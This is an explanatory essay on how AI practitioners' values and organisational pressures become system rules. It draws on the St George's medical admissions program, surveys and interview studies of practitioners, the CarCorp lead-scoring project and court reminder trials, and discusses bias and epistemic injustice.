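# How the values of AI practitioners become system rules, and how those rules can wrong people as knowers

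## How a judgement becomes a rule: the basic ideas and an early case

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to sort people and cases, for example to choose which applicants to interview, which benefit claims to check and which questions a chatbot should decline. Every such system rests on people's judgements about what it should predict, how it should group people and which mistakes matter most. Practitioners are everyone whose decisions shape an AI system, including managers, policy staff, commissioning officials and the annotators who label data, as well as data scientists. When practitioners fix a choice in the system so that it applies to every case, it becomes a system rule, which may be a target, a category, a weight, a cut-off score or a written instruction. Some system rules treat people unfairly. Philosophers have argued that some practices also do people a more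 particular harm called epistemic injustice, which wrongs someone as a knower, meaning a person who understands things and can tell others about them.

### The admissions program at St George's

An early and well-documented case is that of St George's Hospital Medical School in London. Most of the figures come from *A Blot on the Profession*, a British Medical Journal (BMJ) editorial of 5 March 1988, which the AI Incident Database reproduces under the date 1998. The school had about 12 applicants for each of its 150 places. Staff rejected about three-quarters of them on their written applications alone, interviewed the rest and offered places to roughly 70% of those they interviewed.

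Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean, was one of the readers. He found the work slow and thought a computer could do it. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he studied how he and his colleagues screened applicants, then wrote a program to imitate their screening. He also hoped to remove inconsistencies between readers, so that every applicant would get the same evaluation.

Franglen kept modifying the program until, by 1979, its gradings had what the BMJ editorial describes as a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's. IEEE Spectrum instead reports that the program and the human assessors both graded the applicants in 1979 and agreed 90 to 95 percent of the time. A correlation shows how closely two sets of gradings rise and fall together, while agreement is the share of cases in which they are the same. The BMJ's version is safer because it appeared the week after the official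 report. Either way, the test measured only how closely the program copied the panel. If the panel marked women down, a program that did the same would pass, and one that treated women fairly would match the panel a little less well.

By 1982 the program did all the initial selection. The national application form had no question about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth and classified each applicant as "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian". IEEE Spectrum reports that applicants could lose 15 points for having a non-European name and that women lost three on average.

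Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, discovered this by chance in late 1986. Collier (2020), in *A racist episode a necessary reminder*, recalls passing an open office door while William Evans, a junior administrator, was entering applications. Collier asked Evans to change some of one applicant's details and leave the rest alone. The applicant scored 19 as a white man and 37 as a non-white woman. High scores were bad, and Evans explained that the school would interview the first and reject the second. The 18-point gap equals the sum of the two reported penalties. Collier's account deserves some caution because it was published 34 years after the event, but it fits the other figures very well.

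According to the BMJ editorial, as many as 60 of the 2,000 applicants each year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. That is 3% of applicants, or about one for every eight of the roughly 500 interviews the school would have held. Younge (1995), in *Figure it out*, also gives a figure of up to 60 in one year, but only for non-Caucasian candidates. Both figures are upper estimates.

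Collier and a colleague, the psychiatrist Aggrey Burke, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that then enforced Britain's Race Relations Act. The Commission published its report on 25 February 1988 and found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination in its admissions. Four days later, a minister told Parliament that the school accepted the allegations as proven and had revised its procedures (Hansard, *St George's Medical School*, 1988). The Commission did not use its power to serve a formal notice on the school. The school scrapped the program, tried to trace people who might have suffered and offered places to three applicants it had rejected. In *Remembering Dr Aggrey Burke FRCPsych*, the school's successor, City St George's, credits Collier and Burke's report with prompting the inquiry that changed admissions.

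### Model, training data, label, score and threshold

Franglen wrote his rules by hand, while most current systems get theirs through machine learning. The parts of the two kinds of system still correspond closely enough that we can use the St George's program to explain the vocabulary.

A model is a procedure that takes in facts about a case and produces an answer, often a number. In machine learning, a computer adjusts the numbers inside the model until its answers come close to the known answers for a large collection of past cases. These past cases are the training data, and the known answer for each is its label. At St George's, the old applications were the training data and the panel's gradings were the labels, but Franglen did the adjusting himself. Labels like these record what a panel decided about applicants, not whether they would have made good doctors, so a model trained on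 them learns to predict the panel's decisions.

The number that the model gives a new case is the score. In the simplest models the score is a weighted sum: each fact about the case counts for a certain number of points, its weight, and the model adds them up. With the reported figures, the St George's score looked roughly like this:

score = points for everything else on the form + 15 if the name is non-European + 3 if the applicant is a woman

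The threshold is the score at which the system acts. In Collier's test it must have been between 19 and 37, because raising the score from one to the other turned an interview into a rejection. Suppose it was 25. A woman with a non-European name and 5 points from the rest of her form would score 23 and still get an interview. With 10 points from the rest she would score 28 and be rejected, while a white man with the same form would comfortably get an interview. So a penalty applied to everyone in a group changes the outcome only for those it pushes across the threshold. This is why an estimated 60 people a year were denied interviews, rather than every woman and every minority applicant. It is also why a successful applicant from one of those groups is no evidence that the penalty was absent.

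### Four steps from value to practice

The path from the panel's preferences to the rejection letters had four steps. First, someone holds a value, broadly meaning a view about what matters or who deserves what. Second, a group or institution accepts that view as the proper standard for the project, a process called legitimation. Third, practitioners write the standard into the system as a rule. Fourth, the rule shapes what people do. Any step can fail to follow from the one before, and at St George's this happened to some degree at every step.

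Franglen openly wanted speed and consistency. The panel's gradings also favoured men and people with European names, though the panel may never have stated this preference. Collier says the cause was that many members of staff were racist and sexist. The BMJ editorial guesses, more charitably, that selectors in medicine worry about women taking time off for their families and about overseas doctors' command of English, but it adds that everyone who applied on the national form would have had good English. We cannot tell from the gradings alone which motive was at work. They show only a pattern in the readers' decisions, which the program copied without the reasons behind it.

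That pattern became the school's standard indirectly. The school accepted a high match with the panel as proof that the program was good, and in doing so accepted the panel's preferences too. There is no sign that anyone proposed a 15-point penalty and won a vote on it. The school had chances to remove these preferences, but accounts of what happened conflict. Collier writes that a senior committee reviewed the program before the school adopted it and saw nothing wrong. According to IEEE Spectrum, staff who reviewed it some years later noticed that name and place of birth affected the score, but Franglen assured them that these rules came from past admissions data and would make only a marginal difference. Younge reports that the school said it had no idea the program contained a racial element and that no review had ever raised the point. These accounts cannot all be complete, but in each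 of them the school kept treating the program as authoritative.

Evans held an opposing view about fairness, but that was not enough to make it the standard. When he raised the discrimination internally in 1984, his line manager told him that such "matters should be kept confidential", according to a confidential memo that Collier quotes. The Commission later vindicated Evans's view.

Writing a standard down as a rule changes it further. Human readers could react to a whole application, some more harshly than others. The program needed something it could read off a form, so it assigned a set number of points based on surname and birthplace. A Black applicant with an English surname and a London birthplace would presumably have escaped the racial penalty. Several different rules could have satisfied the same standard, as Franglen implied when Collier confronted him and called the program illegal.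 He answered, "It used to be worse." The program partly fulfilled Franglen's hope for equal evaluation by applying the same formula to every applicant. But the formula included the applicant's sex and a guess at their race, so the evaluations were consistent without being fair.

What a rule does in practice is a separate matter again, because people may ignore it, work around it or soften its effects elsewhere. St George's staff followed their rule, and many of them, IEEE Spectrum notes, regarded the program as beyond question. But its effect was partly hidden by clearing, the late round each summer in which British universities fill leftover places with applicants who already have their exam results. Younge reports that 37% of the school's non-Caucasian entrants came in through clearing, against 11% of Caucasian entrants. People whom the program had marked down got the grades and entered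 anyway. As a result, 12% of the school's students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School, and a check of enrolment alone would have found nothing wrong with the program.

A reviewer needs separate evidence for each link between the steps, because prejudice in a team does not prove that its system discriminates, and a discriminating system does not prove that anyone on the team meant it to. An unusual amount of evidence survives from St George's, partly because a written program can be inspected and tested in a way that a reader's private impression cannot, which is one argument for explicit rules.

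### Three kinds of bias

According to the BMJ editorial, the program had added no bias of its own and was "merely reflecting" bias already in the selection process. In 1996, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science recounts, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum divided bias in computer systems into three kinds by source. Pre-existing bias, the kind the editorial described, comes from social institutions and practices. Technical bias comes from technical constraints, such as what a computer can store or measure. Emergent bias arises once people are using the finished system.

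The panel's preferences are a clear case of pre-existing bias. The word "merely" in the BMJ's sentence is harder to accept, because the program could add bias of its own. The form had no question on race, so the program sorted applicants into two groups by surname and birthplace, and any errors in that sorting were technical bias, added to the panel's own. Emergent bias was also possible. Franglen had tuned the program to match the panel's choices in the 1970s, and by 1988 nearly half of all medical school entrants in Britain were women. A penalty on women would become more out of date each year it stayed in place, even if nobody changed the code.

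The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Better data on applicants' race would have made the St George's categories more accurate and the discrimination more precise. The Commission did recommend adding a question about racial origin to the national form, but for monitoring, so that schools could compare applicants with the people they accepted.

### Unequal treatment and wrongs to people as knowers

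Epistemic injustice is a different kind of complaint from those so far, which all concern who got an interview. The British philosopher Miranda Fricker introduced the term in 1998 and developed it in her book *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), where she describes two forms.

Testimonial injustice happens when prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker less credibility than the speaker deserves. One of Fricker's examples is Duwayne Brooks, who saw his friend Stephen Lawrence murdered in London. The police who came to the scene treated Brooks with suspicion and did not energetically follow up what he told them, although he knew where the attackers had last been. Fricker argues that racial prejudice lowered the officers' trust in a truthful witness.

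Hermeneutical injustice occurs when someone cannot understand or express an experience because society has shut their group out of making the shared concepts people use to interpret their lives. Fricker's best-known example is sexual harassment. Until the phrase came into use in the 1970s, a woman whose boss kept touching or propositioning her had trouble explaining what was wrong to other people, and sometimes to herself. Fricker thinks the phrase was missing because women had little part in the law, journalism, publishing and academic work through which a society names things, not because of bad luck.

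In 2012 the American philosopher Kristie Dotson added contributory injustice, which occurs when a marginalised group has worked out a concept and other people refuse to use it. An employer in the 1980s who kept filing every complaint of sexual harassment under "personality clash" would have committed this injustice. The women complaining would have understood their situation, and the employer would have been at fault for refusing to learn their word for it.

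Dotson works in Black feminist philosophy, and writers in that tradition had raised these themes long before Fricker named them. In the 1890s the activist Anna Julia Cooper protested that Black women did not receive full and equal recognition as knowers. In 1988 the postcolonial theorist Gayatri Chakravorty Spivak made a related argument about people who cannot speak for their own interests because others claim to know what those interests are.

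Unequal treatment is about what people get. Wronging someone as a knower is about whether others take their word seriously and whether they have the concepts to make sense of what happens to them. The two often occur together, but one can occur without the other. A doctor who disbelieves a patient because of her accent, but orders the right test anyway out of routine, has wronged her as a knower without giving her worse care. St George's looks more like the reverse, because the program docked points for a name whatever else was on the form, and nobody doubted the applicant's word about her exam results. One could reply that choosing medical students is itself a judgement of people's minds, so a lower score for a foreign name amounts to a lower estimate of the person as a thinker. That may be right, but it needs its own argument, and it raises the separate, disputed question of whether an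 AI system can commit epistemic injustice at all.

The case does not fit hermeneutical injustice easily either. Rejected applicants lacked information about why they had failed and had no way of getting it, but they did have the concept of racial discrimination, which had been in statute law for years. Even Evans, whose warning had no effect, is a doubtful example of testimonial injustice. His manager wanted the matter kept quiet "lest Dr Collier should hear of it", which suggests that the manager believed him.

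## Whose judgement counts in an AI project, and how it gains authority

At St George's, Franglen's idea of good selection became the school's standard, while Evans's objection reached only his line manager. Most projects are less well documented, but anyone reviewing an AI system still has to explain how one view of what the system should do prevailed over others. One possible explanation is that AI systems carry the values of the people who build them, and that these people think differently from everyone else.

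### How far practitioners' priorities differ from the public's

Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022), in *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, surveyed three groups in the United States: AI practitioners, crowd workers (who do small paid tasks online, such as labelling training data), and a sample of the public that matched the census on gender, age, race, region and income. After dropping everyone who failed more than one attention check, the researchers had 140 of the 175 practitioners they recruited, 607 of the 755 crowd workers and 516 of the 743 members of the public.

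Each person picked the five most important of twelve values for AI systems, including safety, privacy, fairness, performance and dignity. They then read about four imaginary systems, which screened loan applicants, diagnosed patients, targeted adverts and recommended films. For some systems they rated how much particular values mattered, and for others they chose between two conflicting values, such as fairness and performance.

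Among the public, 76% put safety in their top five values, and more than 60% chose each of performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners spread their choices more widely, picking fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often than the public did, and safety and performance less often. Crowd workers mostly agreed with the public, though they chose accountability less often.

The ratings show more clearly how large the gaps are. Jakesch and colleagues estimated how much each group differed from the public after adjusting for gender, ethnicity, age, education, politics and a few other characteristics. Their scale appears to run from 0 to 1, so one step, such as from "very important" to "extremely important", would be 0.25.

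| Value | Practitioners compared with the public | Crowd workers compared with the public | Film recommender compared with the bank's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | −0.10 | −0.05 | −0.18 |
| Transparency | −0.09 | −0.03 | −0.16 |
| Privacy | −0.08 | no clear difference | −0.08 |
| Safety | −0.06 | no clear difference | −0.09 |
| Fairness | −0.06 | −0.06 | −0.18 |
| Performance | no clear difference | no clear difference | −0.12 |
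| Autonomy | no clear difference | −0.04 | no clear difference |

*Differences in rated importance, from Jakesch and colleagues. "No clear difference" means that the gap was not statistically significant.*

Practitioners rated most values lower, but never by as much as half a step. They could still choose fairness more often in the first task, because someone can rank fairness above other values while thinking that all of them matter less. For most values, the kind of system affected ratings more than who was answering. All the characteristics together, including the kind of system, explained only 7% to 15% of the variation in ratings. A reviewer can therefore infer very little about what someone thinks is important from the fact that they build AI for a living.

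The make-up of the workforce explains part of the gap. Women were 40% of the practitioners, compared with 52% of the public sample, and Black respondents were 2.2%, compared with 15%. Women and Black respondents gave higher ratings than others, and their smaller numbers among practitioners account for about 15% of the practitioners' lower scores. Practitioners were also more likely to call themselves liberal (52%, compared with 26% of the public), which accounts for about 27% of the difference between the two samples' views of fairness. Surprisingly, people who had experienced discrimination did not rate fairness higher than other people did.

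The weak point is the sample of 175 practitioners. Of these, 156 answered an open call on Twitter and the other 19 came from mailing lists at one large technology company. People who volunteer for a survey on AI ethics may well care more about the subject than their colleagues do.

A rating also leaves out how someone gets from a value to a decision. To study this, Roberts and Zarrin (2025), in *From Values to Frameworks*, interviewed 11 people who develop, market or sell AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. They kept the twelve values and definitions from the earlier survey but replaced its questions with three stories in which the situation gets worse. In one story, an agent assigns jobs to field workers and gives some more work than others. Employers start using its recommendations to decide bonuses and promotions. Then it emerges that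 the agent favours men, younger workers and people without children.

Most interviewees hardly mentioned the twelve values, and many argued from the law, company policy or what the customer wanted. One software engineer, who thought responsibility lay with the user, asked, "If I use OneNote to map a robbery is it OneNote's fault?" An applied scientist thought a correlation with gender, age or parental status was enough to make the system unfair. Roberts and Zarrin sorted the answers into customer-centred, design-centred and ethics-centred reasoning, and found that most people stuck to one kind. Technical staff tended to talk about safeguards, while product and project staff were split between customer-centred and ethics-centred reasoning.

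With only 11 people interviewed, the link to job role is tentative. The sorting also looks unreliable, since the same engineering manager is used as an example of design-centred reasoning in one place and described as consistently customer-focused in another. But the interviews are still useful to reviewers as a warning that someone may defend a system rule without mentioning a value. For example, saying "the customer can switch it off" is a judgement about who should be responsible for harm.

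### How one view becomes the standard

Judgements in an AI project often gain authority from the rank of the people who make them. For *It is currently hodgepodge*, Varanasi and Goyal (2023) interviewed 23 practitioners from 10 organisations. One engineer said that discussions about which values should go into the model "happened above my pay grade", and that the ethics had already been "cleared" when the project arrived. Stack Overflow's *Ethical AI isn't just how you build it* (2022) describes the same sequence, in which a senior manager decides to build a system for a particular client and engineers apply the company's ethical principles only much later. The staff who look after those principles rarely have the power to stop the project.

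A client's judgement can override everyone else's. One team in Varanasi and Goyal's study was building software to manage street lighting and wanted to prioritise high-crime areas so that their streets would stay lit. The client objected that vandals there would only break the lights again and repairs would pile up. The proposal went into the backlog, and the team stopped pursuing it. The objection may have been sound, but no one is reported to have asked the people who lived on those streets.

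Engineers still have plenty to decide, since managers may choose the word "fairness" and leave engineers to work out what it means. Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 practitioners with experience across 23 countries for *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*. When asked who works out what a fairness requirement means in practice, nine named technical or subject experts, seven named mixed teams and only four named managers.

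Teams settle other questions without debate, based on the data they have. When Boufaied and colleagues asked how teams arrive at fairness requirements, 11 interviewees described work on the data, such as checking for imbalances, cleaning and removing outliers. One had too few examples of customers with incomes above 10 million dollars to model them, so treated them as outliers. The same reasoning could remove any small group from a system, and anyone reading the project's records would see only routine data cleaning.

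Judgements gain authority when they are backed by numbers. Three of Varanasi and Goyal's interviewees said that their teams put off values that had no benchmark (a standard measure for comparison), such as avoiding harm. In Boufaied and colleagues' study, only three of the 26 participants used explicit measures of fairness. Twelve did little or no fairness testing, and 11 relied on ordinary performance scores. One of them said that a model with more than 80% accuracy is fair. Suppose a model makes the right yes-or-no decision for 90% of a majority group of 900 people and for 50% of a minority group of 100. It gets 860 of the 1,000 cases right, so its accuracy of 86% would count as fair by that standard, even though its decisions about the minority group are no more accurate than a coin toss.

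Standard documents can hide or reveal the judgements a team makes. A model card is a form that describes how a team built a model, what data it used and what the model is for. In *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (Widder, 2024), an AI engineer complains that filling in the card is "subjective", because a colleague might answer differently. His team was writing software to generate the answers automatically. But a reviewer would want to see where colleagues' answers differ, because those differences show where someone used judgement. A senior engineer in Varanasi and Goyal's study, by contrast, found that model cards helped people in other roles notice values that the team had missed.

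If the requirements document omits a concern, the team may never discuss it. One of Boufaied and colleagues' interviewees had no fairness requirement, "so there wasn't a trade off". Ten of the 26 interviewees said their organisations kept no official record of fairness requirements. One of these teams handled everything in internal meetings, so a reviewer would have to rely on people's memories.

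Deadlines usually make it harder to change choices already made. Sixteen of the 26 left fairness out of the decision when it competed with performance, usability or delivery dates. Six treated it as negotiable, and four put it first, sometimes extending the deadline. Malone-Gawu (2025), in *Beyond the Algorithm*, heard similar accounts from nine practitioners of speed and efficiency taking priority over ethical reflection. An engineer told Varanasi and Goyal that a fairness problem found late usually comes from the data, and that fixing it can mean rebuilding the model. Early choices therefore become hard to question, even when the original reasons for them were weak.

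### Whose complaints get a hearing

Widder interviewed 75 people between 2021 and 2023, including developers, researchers, open-source contributors and activists. Fifty-seven were men, 13 were women and four were non-binary. Many saw ethics forms as a chore that kept them from their real work of building systems. One machine learning engineer, the only woman on her team, worked out how to do the release paperwork for one product and then had to do it for every later one.

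Another woman worked on virtual reality software that showed users a pair of white hands. She was the only woman of colour on her team, and she asked for a choice of skin colours and for controls that someone with one hand could use. She first cited research on diversity and argued that more users would come back. Then she spoke from experience, saying that it had been jarring to see white hands in place of her own. But she held back, because she worried that colleagues would attribute her view to who she was. The team told her that nobody had asked for these features. They made the hands grey, which she disliked.

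Widder concludes that the more AI ethics relies on numbers and model cards for its standing, the harder it becomes for people to be heard when they speak from experience. His claim that the two effects are equal and opposite goes beyond his evidence, since interviews cannot measure either effect. The virtual reality case does not quite fit his argument either, because her published research failed along with her personal testimony, and the winning argument was that no paying customer wanted the change. Widder also grants that numbers can help excluded people be heard. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru measured how facial recognition performed across gender and skin type, and their results reached the US Congress.

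Some of Widder's interviewees came to him after their employers had ignored their concerns, so we cannot use his study to estimate how often complaints fail. But it does suggest that a reviewer should ask to see the requests that a team closed without acting on them, including who made each one and what reason they got. "Nobody asked for it" is worth following up as a reason, because the person who made the request had asked for it.

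### Individual values or organisational culture

Researchers disagree about which of these influences matters most. Software that examines medical images needs a cut-off for counting a cell as diseased. A designer who most fears missing a disease will choose a cut-off that flags more cells than one chosen by a designer who most fears alarming healthy patients. Kraemer, van Overveld and Peterson use examples like this in *Is there an ethics of algorithms?* (2011) to argue that some algorithms are value-laden, meaning that two people with different values can each have a rational reason to design the same algorithm differently. On this view, the reviewer should ask the designer which mistake they most wanted to avoid.

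The argument shows that someone has to make a value judgement, but it leaves open whether the designer is free to make it, since a hospital or a regulator could dictate the cut-off. Those who stress organisational culture think designers usually have little such freedom. Boufaied and colleagues found no meaningful differences by role, seniority or region in how their interviewees dealt with fairness, and concluded that the problem is structural and industry-wide. But 26 interviewees are too few to rule out such differences, especially when they are spread over so many countries and jobs.

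A larger survey by scholars at the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo offers some support. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports that more than half of the 421 developers surveyed had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. Those developers were probably not using the project to express their values, though some may have approved of it at the time and changed their minds. If culture is the main cause, replacing the designer would change little, and the people to question are the managers and clients who set the requirements and whoever decides what earns a promotion.

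In *Engaging the Ethics of Data Science in Practice*, Barocas and Boyd (2017) dispute critics' common assumption that data scientists are careless about ethics. The data scientists they interviewed were constantly making ethical decisions without calling them that. These data scientists asked whether their data covered the whole population, what error rate they could defend and when a model should be easier to explain even if that made it less accurate. One was unsure whether to include people's gender in his data, because including it would let him test the model for bias, but leaving it out would let him say that gender had played no part. When asked directly about ethics, many said "this is not my area". Barocas and Boyd add that some disputes come from real conflicts between values, which would remain even if designers were more careful.

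Their essay does not state how many people they interviewed or how they chose them. It does suggest that a reviewer who gets nothing by asking an engineer about ethics may still get a full account of what the team valued by asking why it accepted a 7% error rate.

People can think carefully about methods without ever questioning the goal. Obi and Gray, in *Auditing Practitioner Judgment for Algorithmic Fairness Implications*, watched five graduate students plan AI systems in two one-hour sessions. In a session on imitating a famous person, the students discussed whether they could use faces from airport surveillance without permission, and whether a computer-generated face might match a real person's. None of them questioned the goals they had been given. They had little reason to, since they were doing an exercise for researchers, but an engineer who is given a project after its ethics have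 been "cleared" is in much the same position.

None of these studies properly separates the two explanations. To do that, researchers would have to give the same task to different designers in one organisation, and to similar designers in different organisations, then compare the systems they built. The interviews better support the organisational explanation for which values get time and money. Individual values probably matter more where the organisation gives no guidance. For example, in a team with no written definition of fairness, the result depends heavily on who does the work.

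Surveys of attitudes cannot show whose judgement counts in an AI project, because they do not connect anyone's answers to a system. Jakesch and colleagues asked about imaginary systems and what developers ought to do, not what the practitioners they surveyed had built or whether those practitioners had any say in it. People can also mean different things by the same word. The survey defined a fair system as one that "treats all people equally", and Franglen might well have endorsed that value, whatever his program did.

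### Tracing a rule back to a decision

A reviewer will usually find it easier to start from one system rule, such as a cut-off, a category or the omission of a group from the data, than from a general question about who is in charge. The reviewer might look for the earliest record of the rule in the code, the task tracker or the minutes. The person who introduced it can say what else they considered and who could have overruled them. The reviewer should speak separately to anyone who objected, since their account may differ from the official one, as it did at St George's.

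The answers will often be that there was no data, that the client wanted it, that everyone uses this benchmark or that time ran out. These reasons can all be true, but they explain why a view prevailed without showing that it was right. The reviewer then has to ask what the team would have done with better data or another month. If the team would have chosen differently, the current rule is a stopgap, and someone should be assigned to revisit it.

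To help judge how much a rule depends on one person, a reviewer can ask two or three team members to set it again independently, without looking at the current value, and to write down their reasons. If their answers differ widely, the system probably reflects the judgement of whoever set the rule first. If they agree, their written reasons may show whether they share an argument or only a habit, and someone from outside the team should also try setting the rule.

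## Framing the problem and setting the project's scope

System rules often come from decisions that people made before there was any code. Framing means deciding what problem the system should solve and in whose terms to state it. Setting the scope means deciding which people, data, effects and alternatives the team will consider. Each choice limits the other. If a city frames homelessness as a question of who should get the next free bed, the number of beds falls outside the project.

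### How "lead quality" became a credit score above 500

Outsiders rarely see a team make these choices. Passi and Barocas (2019) could describe them closely in *Problem Formulation and Fairness* because one of them worked for six months in 2017 as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce company. The project was for a subsidiary they call CarCorp, which collects the details of people who want to buy a car on credit but have poor credit scores or little credit history. CarCorp sells these details, known as leads, to car dealers. Its project manager wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

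The business staff first had to decide what made a lead good. Some thought it depended on the person's salary, others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They all agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business, so they settled on financeability, meaning how likely the person was to get a loan through the dealer. Dealers were the paying customers, which explains the choice. Nobody in Passi and Barocas's account spoke for the borrowers. By this definition, a lead was good if the dealer could arrange a loan, even at a ruinous interest rate.

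Dealers approve loans in different ways, so the business and data science teams next defined a good lead as one that a particular dealer would finance. They now had to match each person with the dealer most likely to approve a loan, which made the dealers' past decisions the standard. But dealers had little reason to tell CarCorp which leads they had approved, and few did. The data scientists said that matching was impossible without more of this data and advised the business team to start collecting it.

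Meanwhile, both teams looked for something they could use straight away. Credit scores count for a lot in loan decisions, and CarCorp had approximate score ranges for about 10% of its leads. American law barred it from getting exact scores from credit bureaus without each person's consent. The business team asked whether machine learning could predict the ranges for the other 90%. The project now used a credit score as a proxy for a dealer's decision, and ignored anything else the dealer might have weighed in an applicant's favour. Some health systems have similarly used the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for the patient's need.

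The last change came from a problem with data cleaning. One supplier's ranges might run from 476 to 525 and another's from 451 to 500, so a data scientist had to reconcile them. Business analysts proposed a single cutoff of 500, which would make most of this work unnecessary. Market analysis, and to some extent word of mouth in the trade, suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances of a loan. A good lead became a person with a score above 500, which excluded everyone below it, including people whom some dealer would have accepted.

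Suppose a woman with a credit score of 480 lives near a dealer who often lends to people like her. CarCorp would have sent her details to that dealer under the matching version, but to nobody under the version with a cut-off of 500. Passi and Barocas point out that matching, though it looks fairer here, would also have repeated any prejudice in the dealers' past decisions, while the cut-off might have led dealers to consider people they usually passed over. The teams did not explicitly debate the ethics of either version.

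CarCorp never put the 500 rule into use, so no borrower lost a loan because of it. Many leads had scores between 476 and 525, and the models did little better than chance on these. Free tax data did not help, and the team could not tell whether paid data would help without buying it. Two months later the company halted the project. The study is therefore evidence of how a team arrives at a question. It covers a single project, though Passi and Barocas saw similar dynamics in several others at the company.

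Afterwards, a business analyst blamed the difficulty of telling one kind of bad credit from another, since people have thousands of reasons for it and many never appear in any data. That explains why the team could not predict credit scores, but it no longer addresses the original question of how to give dealers better leads.

### The framing trap and its relatives

In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) distinguish three frames, each wider than the last. In the algorithmic frame, a team asks only how well the model's outputs match the labels. At CarCorp, this meant asking how often the model correctly placed people above or below a credit score of 500. In the data frame, the team also questions the inputs and labels, for example whether the credit ranges are reliable and whether they are less accurate for some groups. The sociotechnical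 frame adds the people and institutions around the model, so the team would also ask what dealers do with the leads and what kinds of loans people get.

The framing trap is the failure to model the whole system in which fairness matters. Selbst and colleagues' main example is the risk score that many American courts use to decide whether to release a defendant before trial. A developer may guarantee that the score keeps racial disparity within a certain limit, but a judge makes the decision and may ignore the score. Suppose a tool recommends jailing 20 of every 100 defendants in each of two racial groups. Judges follow every recommendation for the first group but release half of the people it would jail in the second. The first group then goes to jail at twice the rate of the second, but a test of the tool alone would find no disparity.

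Selbst and colleagues describe four more traps. Developers fall into the portability trap when they move a system to a setting that its assumptions do not fit, such as from hiring to criminal justice. The formalism trap is treating a mathematical definition as a full account of fairness, which also depends on procedure and context and remains contested. The ripple effect trap is overlooking how a system changes the behaviour and values of those around it. For instance, a judge who sees a dangerousness score at every sentencing may start to give less weight to rehabilitation. The solutionism trap is failing to consider that the best solution may involve no new technology.

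They recommend checking for the traps in roughly the reverse order, so that a team begins by asking whether to build anything. They argue from theory and examples, so they don't establish how often real projects fall into each trap. The CarCorp project fits well with their warning about "closure by redefinition of the problem", a phrase they borrow from the sociology of technology for cases where people change the problem until it suits a solution they already have or can easily make.

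### Predicting who will miss court, or helping people attend

Courts want defendants to turn up for their hearings, and a team could turn that goal into two quite different projects.

| | Who will miss court? | What would help people attend? |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence needed | Records of past defendants | A comparison of similar people with and without help |
| Result | A risk score for each person | An estimate of how well each kind of help works |
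| What the court can do | Release, set bail or detain | Send reminders, offer transport or childcare |
| Test of success | Accurate predictions | Fewer missed hearings |

Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues (2017), in *Interventions over Predictions*, argue that the debate about bias and accuracy in risk scores has neglected the scores' purpose. Fixed facts such as criminal history may predict behaviour well, but a court learns little from them about how to change it. Even a factor that can be changed may be the wrong one to target. In one of their examples, intensive policing causes both more arrests and more resentment of the police. Resentment then predicts arrest, but a programme to reduce resentment would leave the policing, and so the arrests, much as before. To learn what works, researchers need to compare people who received some help with similar people who did not, ideally by choosing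 at random who receives it.

A good trial has now tested one simple kind of help, text message reminders before court hearings. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Reminders Reduce Incarceration for Missed Court Dates*, randomly assigned 5,709 clients of a public defender's office in California to receive reminders or none. After the first scheduled hearing, judges issued arrest warrants for 12.1% of clients without reminders and 9.7% of those with them. Over the whole trial, 6.2% of clients without reminders went to jail over a missed hearing, compared with 4.8% of those with reminders.

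The messages cost about 60 cents per person per case. Avoiding one warrant means messaging roughly 40 people, at a cost of about $24, and keeping one person out of jail means messaging about 70, at a cost of about $43, not counting the cost of building the software. The jail figure is much less certain, because the true reduction could plausibly be as small as 0.2 percentage points. Of five earlier trials of text reminders, two found clear improvements, two found smaller ones that could have been chance, and one found a slight increase in warrants that could also have been chance.

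The text reminders did not require anyone to predict which clients would forget. But they did not prevent most of the missed hearings, and Chohlas-Wood and colleagues note that a text may not help someone who has no transport or childcare or cannot leave work. Selbst and colleagues raise a similar worry about prediction, that failing to appear may in practice be a proxy for being poor. Court records show who missed a hearing, but a team that asks what would help has a reason to listen to the defendants, who know why they missed it.

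Prediction still has uses. A judge who must decide today whether to release a particular person cannot rely only on the average effect of a text message. If a court can afford only a few free rides, a prediction could help it choose who gets them. Many supporters of risk scores also want them to replace cash bail, which keeps people in jail when they cannot pay. Barabas and colleagues would use machine learning to suggest which kinds of help to test. But where help is as cheap as a text message, it makes sense to try it before building a system to decide whom to detain.

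### Deciding whether to build at all

Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, use "non-development" for a decision not to build a proposed system and "abandonment" for a decision to stop building or using one. They found 91 abandoned systems in a public database of AI incidents. Ethical concerns played a part in 81 of these cases, and 77 of the systems were already in use when organisations dropped them. Chappidi and Singh also surveyed 28 practitioners, who described 12 abandoned projects and five others that they thought their organisations should have abandoned. Ethical concerns came up in only three of those 17 cases, compared with 14 for technical and data problems and nine for a shortage of resources.

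Much of this contrast comes from Chappidi and Singh's sources. An incident database records harm that became public, whereas a project cancelled internally seldom makes the news. The survey is also too small to represent the industry. Still, CarCorp fits the survey's pattern. The company stopped because the model was poor, so better data would have removed the only objection on record. Many of the practitioners expected their organisations to return to an abandoned project if they had more time or staff. Chappidi and Singh therefore recommend writing down what would have to change before anyone restarts one.

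Few of the practitioners reported any formal process for deciding whether to build. One had warned a client that a system for extracting details from leases might make things up, but the client "favored an AI-integrated solution first". Finding out late can have serious consequences. *The Situate AI Guidebook* (Kawakami, Coston and colleagues, 2024) reports that Michigan's unemployment agency used a fraud detection system for more than two years before realising that over 90% of the cases it flagged were false.

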